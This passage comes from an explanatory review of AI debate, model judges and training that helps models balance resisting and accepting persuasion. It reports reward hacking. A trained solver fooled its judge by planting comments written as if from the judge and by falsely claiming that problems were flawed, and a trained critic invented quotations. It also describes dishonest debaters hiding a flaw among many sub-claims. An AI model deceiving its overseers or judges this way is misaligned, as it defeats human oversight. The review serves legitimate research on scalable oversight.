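| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Apart from Gemma-3-4B, the models in the table were still far more accurate than people after the debate, although the paper's title might suggest that people are better judges. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. Among the models, only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had much more room to improve.

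Carro and colleagues contrast the improvement after debate with the result of consultancy, where people heard a single adviser and their scores went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the two groups started at different levels. The reported percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the 9-point gap between their final scores has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is fairly good, but this study alone doesn't establish that debate works better than consultancy.

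Carro and colleagues also told some model judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13.1% of questions correctly before the debate and 8.1% after it. The model may just have been following the instruction, so these results don't necessarily show that it resists correction.

Very weak judges do badly in several of these studies, apparently because a judge below some level of ability can't use the arguments at all. Gemma-3-4B fell to the level of guessing, Gemma 7B did better without debate in a 2024 study, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing from a critic.

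Human judgements are more reliable when the less confident ones are discarded. When Khan and colleagues discarded judgements that people had made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. In Carro and colleagues' study, the same threshold raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Combining several people's votes also helped, but letting them discuss the debate afterwards didn't.

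### Changing how one side presents its case

In most of these experiments, the two debaters were copies of the same model with similar instructions, so neither had much advantage in style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one side such an advantage in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had altered one side's presentation by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length, or by exploiting people's tendency to cling to what they read first.

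The alterations shifted verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was telling the truth. The estimates for the four types of alteration ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant by itself. Some alterations changed more than style. For example, a longer argument contained an additional supporting reason, so it may have deserved some of its extra votes.

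If judges were evenly split beforehand, a shift of 8.6 points means that *ws*/σ is about 0.22 in the formula for debate. In the earlier example, the same advantage would reduce the truthful side's chance of winning from 84% to 78%, which would make debate less reliable but still useful. But only about half the verdicts in the detective debates were right. The researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often thought guilty, so the truth had little advantage and even a small difference in style could decide the outcome.

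We can't infer from the study how often such alterations would sway model judges, because Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on six models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. This selection probably also makes the effect on people larger than it would be for randomly chosen alterations.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

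### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments used debaters that were not trained to win, which is an important gap because training could teach a debater to exploit the judge's weaknesses. As a substitute for training, a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues generated many critiques and kept the best. According to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the best critiques added little.

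Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters, using a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. In the ordinary condition, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted it. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic that saw the solution and earned a reward when the judge rejected it.

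Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It claimed that problems were flawed, used authoritative language and inserted comments written as if they came from the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

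Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between ordinary training and training on known answers. The stability is more useful than the two-point gain, because on real tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop ordinary training.

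Debate worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critic's statements. In early runs without a limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think training will usually teach debaters to exploit the judge without restrictions of this kind.

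The critic's reward also encourages it to reject every solution, including correct ones. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but after training it hardly ever did. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals. Extra rounds may be worthwhile mainly when the judge can't check a critique for itself.

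The researchers also trained a critic using the known answers. It quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent to reward good arguments reliably.

Training went less well in another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions in that study also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited how much reasoning it could write. Kenton and colleagues' own results come only from mathematics, where a sound argument is easier to recognise than in a dispute about values or policy.

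### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. In other debates, the honest side may know that a claim is false without being able to say where the argument goes wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a claim into many smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither side has enough computing power to find the false one.

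The paper's example is deciding whether a large number is prime. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that such a number is prime by making 100 claims, each stating that a certain range contains no factor. If only one range contains a factor, only one claim is false. The opponent would have to find the factor to identify that claim, which is impractical for very large numbers. If the opponent has to pick one claim to dispute, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. A judge who treats the failure to find a flaw as proof will side with the dishonest debater.

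The judge could run a quick test here, but most arguments have no such test. A long safety analysis, for example, might have a mistake somewhere in hundreds of plausible steps. This problem is separate from persuasive style, because it would mislead even a judge who ignored style completely.

Prover-estimator debate changes what the honest side has to do. One debater, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true and doesn't have to find the false one. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 parts a 99% chance. If these chances were independent, the probability that all the parts are true would be

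$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so the estimator can maintain that the whole claim is probably false without locating the flaw.

The prover can win only by showing that some of these probabilities are wrong. But if the prover can't tell which part is false either, it has no good target, because proving that a part is true only shows that an estimate of 99% was nearly right. The debate can continue by splitting the disputed part further, with rewards for both sides in every round. If the prover hides a flaw again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of parts, or one in ten thousand with 100 parts. Small errors could still matter for a claim whose truth depends on tiny differences in probability.

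Obfuscation is one example of a wider problem: honesty may take much more work than lying. The original theory assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2,500 steps (50²) instead of about a million billion (2⁵⁰).

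These mathematical results assume that debaters follow the best available strategy, and it is uncertain how well they describe trained language models. The estimator also needs accurate probabilities. In the biology experiment by Igoe and colleagues, frontier models' probabilities were no better overall than always answering 50%. An estimator that inaccurate would give a dishonest prover many errors to attack. Training did improve a smaller model's estimates in that experiment.

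## Making models accept good arguments and resist bad ones

Developers can train a model to accept good arguments and resist bad ones, or they can change how the arguments reach it. A change that makes a model resist bad arguments can easily make it resist good ones too, and a change that makes it accept good arguments can easily make it accept bad ones.

### Why one-sided training fails

If the user argues for a wrong answer in every training example, refusing to change is always right, so the model can learn to refuse without reading the argument and become stubborn. It can likewise learn to always give way, and become gullible, if the user is right in every example. In signal detection terms, both kinds of training move the criterion, λ, but don't reward better sensitivity, *d′*.

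Altering a trained model's activations can also make it keep wrong answers along with right ones. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3-4B whether it was sure of its answers and shifted its activations in a direction associated with keeping right answers. The model then abandoned none of its right answers, down from 6.1%, but it corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, down from 13.8%, and accuracy stayed the same. Applying the shift only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the gain would have been 6.9 points.

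Prompts can cause the same problem. When Shapira and colleagues used prompts that discouraged sycophancy towards the user, models also became less likely to follow sources described as reliable. In the frontier models, the drop in sycophancy and the drop in following these sources had a correlation of 0.87.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, checks for such damage by presenting the model with both a statement and its opposite. Llama-3-8B agreed with users who preferred cats and with users who preferred dogs. Altering its activations to discourage agreement reduced this tendency to agree with both sides by 89%, but also reduced agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test that used only false statements would have missed the reduced agreement with facts, because the model already rejected nearly all false statements.

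### How preference optimisation works

The two best-documented attempts to train both skills use direct preference optimisation (DPO). It resembles RLHF but needs no separate reward model. The training data consist of pairs of replies to the same conversation, one marked as better. Training makes the better reply more likely, and the worse one less likely, than they were in a copy of the model from before training. For each pair it reduces the loss

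$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-bm}\right), \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

where *y*_w is the better reply, *y*_l the worse one, π the model in training and π₀ the copy. If the better reply has become twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, *m* is ln 4, or about 1.4. The constant *b* sets how large *m* must grow before the pair has little further effect.

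DPO trains a model to favor the reply labeled as better in each pair, so, like RLHF, it can teach sycophancy if the labels favor sycophantic replies. The methods below use questions with known answers to decide which reply is better.

### Persuasion-Balanced Training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) generated its pairs from conversations about trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second model usually copied the first one's answer and they had nothing to argue about.

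From then on, the models took turns, each writing several alternative replies. A persuader argued from logic, emotion or its own credibility, and a listener followed an instruction either to accept or to resist. Each alternative started a new branch, so one question produced a tree of possible conversations. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

The score of a reply *y* counts its own answer and all the answers that follow from it:

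$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

correct(*y*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over the next replies. Suppose one reply defends the right answer and two more right answers follow, for a score of 3. An alternative reply at the same point accepts a wrong answer, which ends the branch with a score of 0. The first reply is then labeled preferred and the second rejected.

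Taken literally, this sum can also reward delaying the right answer. A reply that accepts the right answer ends the branch and earns one point, while a reply that repeats a wrong answer may lead to several later replies that give the right one. This may be one reason pairs favouring resistance were more common. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of these pairs to balance the set, and used another model to check that the two replies in each pair gave different answers. They then trained models to imitate the preferred replies before applying DPO.

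For comparison, they trained other copies of the model, some only on pairs that favoured resisting and some only on pairs that favoured accepting. In the table, the first number is the percentage of right answers the model kept when presented with a wrong one, and the second is the percentage of wrong answers it corrected.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
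| None | 25 / 66 | 27 / 59 | 55 / 62 |
| Accept only | 21 / 63 | 28 / 57 | 42 / 66 |
| Resist only | 65 / 22 | 55 / 19 | 51 / 14 |
| Both (PBT) | 53 / 59 | 62 / 60 | 80 / 69 |

Balanced training gave every model its best average of the two rates. For Llama-3.1-70B, these rates imply that *d′* rose from 0.41 to 1.34, even though all the training conversations came from much smaller models. Resist-only training made every model stubborn. It didn't even help the 70B model keep right answers, because in some training runs the model stopped answering questions altogether.

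The table is weaker evidence that accept-only training makes models gullible, since the smaller models changed little. The clearest evidence comes from a separate test in which an adversary argued for misinformation. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the misinformation 61% of the time before training, 86% after accept-only training, 15% after resist-only training and 23% after balanced training.

Balanced training made the smaller models less accurate before anyone challenged their answers. On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B's initial accuracy fell from 61.6% to 54.7%, while the 70B model's did not fall.

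The trained model seems to have learned to compare answers rather than arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the trained Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers, using six features that included how confident each side sounded. Two of the features, the probabilities the model gave to its current answer and to the proposed one, predicted 95.9% of its decisions, and adding the other four raised this only to 96.4%. A model that kept whichever answer it found more plausible would have behaved in much the same way. None of the features measured the quality of the argument, though, so argument quality may still have affected the decisions by changing those probabilities.

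Balanced training also made teams of models more reliable. When an untrained 70B model discussed trivia with an untrained 8B model, the team did well if the 8B model spoke first but badly if the 70B model did. The first speaker is also the first to read the other's answer, and the 70B model often switched to the 8B model's answer. The difference in team scores between the two orders was 82% of the difference between the models' solo scores, and balanced training of the 70B model reduced it to 18%.

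### DuET-PD's training method

Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on half of the DuET-PD questions and tested it on the rest. GPT-4o mini wrote an ideal reply to each of the user's three messages, a refutation if the user was wrong and an affirmation if the user was right. Each message produced two preference pairs, one favouring this reply over the model's original reply and one favouring the right answer afterwards. The full set, called Holistic, also included pairs favouring right first answers and had 48,332 pairs in total. A smaller set, called Resist, left out the affirmations.

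The table shows the percentage of right answers the model gave up and of wrong answers it corrected after three messages.

| Version | Exam, misled | Exam, corrected | Safety, misled | Safety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Cautious prompt | 94.8 | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Resist | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Holistic | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

On the exam questions, resist-only training changed little except the criterion. The rates imply that λ rose from −2.0 to +1.3, while *d′* barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.44. Holistic training raised *d′* only to 0.62, and the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers.

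Holistic training worked far better on the safety questions, where the model resisted most misleading messages and accepted about as many corrections as before. However, the right answer to these questions is always the safe option, so the model may have learned to recognise that option whatever the user said. Its accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89%, which fits this explanation. This rise also left only about 52 wrong answers on which to measure correction.

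More training data made the model better at keeping right answers but worse at correcting wrong ones. After training on a fifth of the Holistic set, the model corrected 86% of its wrong safety answers and gave up 25% of its right ones. Training on the full set lowered both percentages. A developer who cares about correction may therefore want to stop training early.

### Training a model against its own objections

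*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) introduced Self-Disagreement, a newer method that needs no second model. The model answers a question, argues against its own answer in a separate context, and then must judge the objection before answering again. It objects to right and wrong answers alike and never sees the answer key.

The method uses reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers instead of preference pairs. Leaving out a penalty for unreadable output, the reward is

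$$R = c_{first} + w\,c_{final} + 0.4\,c_{ruling} - 0.5\,(\text{caved} + \text{stubborn})$$

where each *c* is 1 if that part is right and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* is 2 if the first answer and the objection are both wrong, and 1 otherwise. A model that starts with the right answer, correctly rejects the objection and keeps its answer earns 2.4 points. If it accepts the objection and caves, it earns 0.5. A model that starts with a wrong answer earns 1.4 for accepting a right objection and −0.5 for refusing it. The difference is 1.9 points in both cases, so the reward itself doesn't favour either stubbornness or surrender.

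The researchers tested the trained models on 327 questions against 17 challengers. The rate at which the models kept right answers against wrong challenges rose from 53.3% to 88.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 25.1% to 89.5% in Gemma-2 9B. But both models also accepted right challenges less often. Qwen's rate fell from 84.1% to 53.3% and Gemma's from 93.2% to 55.4%. The implied *d′* rose from 1.08 to 1.30 in Qwen and from 0.82 to 1.39 in Gemma, so both models got better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, but much of the change, especially in Qwen, came from a stricter criterion for accepting any challenge.

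At these rates, training helps Qwen only if Qwen is right in more than about 46% of the disputes where exactly one side is right. For Gemma, the threshold is about 37%. If most of the objections a model receives are corrections from experts, its user could be worse off with the trained version. The trained models may lean towards keeping their answers because of the objections used in training. Even when a model's first answer is wrong, the objection may propose another wrong answer, so accepting an objection is seldom the right choice.

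Neither training on accuracy alone nor asking the untrained model to review its answer produced this improvement. The content of the challenges mattered too. On nine public benchmarks, the full method raised Qwen's accuracy after a challenge by 5.9 points, compared with 2.7 points for a version in which the challenge had nothing to do with the model's answer.

All three training methods reward right answers rather than good reasons, so a model can do well by relying on what it already knows, like the imaginary receiver that ignored the arguments about rainfall in Rome and London. A more direct method would pair a good and a flawed argument for the same conclusion and reward the model for moving further toward that conclusion after the good one.

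*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that agents rewarded for their final answers began, during training, to ignore each other's reasoning and output only an answer. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", but an agent could presumably learn to insert these without considering the other agents' reasoning.

### Measures that need no training

The basic check for each measure below is whether it lowers the misleading rate without lowering the correction rate. The table adds a more specific check for each measure and marks those that haven't been tested directly on whether they help a model accept good arguments and reject bad ones.

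| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Check that correction survives | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be cautious | Giving in to pressure | Almost none | Does the model still follow reliable sources? | Yes, with mixed results |
| Room for a full reply | Answering before reasoning | Longer replies | Score the answer only after the reply is complete | Only for challenges without reasons |
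| Independent first answer | Copying someone else's answer | One extra call | Compare runs that show and hide the first answer | None |
| Both sides together | Deferring to a lone speaker | Someone must write the other side | Does a good correction still beat a poor defence? | Partial |
| Both orders | Favouring first or last place | Twice as many calls | Count right verdicts lost because the orders disagree | None |
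| Criteria written in advance | Changing standards between cases | One extra call per question | Try good arguments that the criteria didn't foresee | None, consistency only |
| Specialised judge | Erratic verdicts | Training data | Test good arguments unlike the training data | None, consistency only |
| Panel of judges | One judge's quirks | One call per member | Count good arguments that only a minority accepts | None, consistency only |

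Instructions are easy to add but unreliable. Tan and colleagues instructed the model to accept correct information and not be swayed by incorrect information. This helped it do both on safety questions, but hardly helped on the exam. In Lee's experiment with Qwen3-4B, an instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

Letting the model write more before its final answer helped much more. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones after the user objected without giving a reason. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and the objection raised accuracy by 5.7 points instead of lowering it by 1.3. Lee tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the objections contained no arguments, so the benefit could be smaller against a persuasive but wrong explanation.

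An independent first answer shows how the model responds before anyone influences it. It's safest to record this answer but leave it out of the prompt containing the arguments, because seeing an earlier answer affects how readily models switch. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents were better at keeping a right minority answer than at correcting a wrong one. It attributes this to a bias towards their first answer, though subject knowledge could produce the same pattern. The record also makes it possible to compare the effect of the arguments with that of simply asking the model to reconsider. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three models that reconsidered hard exam questions alone did at least as well as models that debated them.

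In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, showing both sides together lowered the misleading rate but also the correction rate. The opposing case also needs to be an honest attempt, because a poor argument may win if a weak model writes the case against it.

If swapping the order of the arguments changes the verdict, the judge can call a tie or pass the case to a person. But a judge biased toward longer or more confident arguments will choose them in either order, so a consistent verdict doesn't show that it picked the better argument.

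### Written criteria, specialised judges and panels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence on the last three measures in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. They measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdict, and how many verdicts would have to change for a judge's choices to form a consistent ranking. On the harder set, where one model had written all six answers, even the most consistent of 13 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict on 25% of pairs.

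When the judge wrote criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair of answers, the first measure fell by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. If Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by the same proportion, it would still change its verdict on 21% of pairs. Feng and colleagues conclude that, without fixed criteria, judges shift their standards to suit the answers they are comparing. A persuader could exploit that by arguing for whichever standard favours its side, so it makes sense to write the criteria before the judge reads any arguments.

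However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always choosing the longer answer. Among the 13 models, the more consistent judges tended to make fewer errors on a set of questions where the wrong answer was designed to look appealing (a rank correlation of 0.80). This makes consistency useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show that criteria help any particular judge resist an appealing wrong answer.

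Five of six judges with specialised training changed their verdicts on 21–35% fewer pairs than the models they were trained from. The sixth changed its verdicts more often, which the researchers attribute partly to biases in its training data. Even the best of the six changed its verdict on 44% of the harder pairs, so choosing a stronger general model would have helped more.

Combining the separate verdicts of three different models helped little on the harder set. The combined verdict of three strong models changed on 24.5% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for the best of them alone. For three weaker models, the figures were 40.0% and 41.5%. Adding more models to a panel won't remove a weakness for some persuasive style if they all share it.

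Judges usually did worse when they discussed a case before deciding. When copies of Qwen3-4B took different roles in the discussion, such as critic and scientist, the share of harder pairs with a changed verdict rose from 39% to 65%. For a larger Qwen model it fell from 65% to 52%, but the same model working alone had a rate of 41% in the study's main test, so the improvement may only reflect an unusually poor baseline. These results don't show how well a single judge decides after hearing two advocates.
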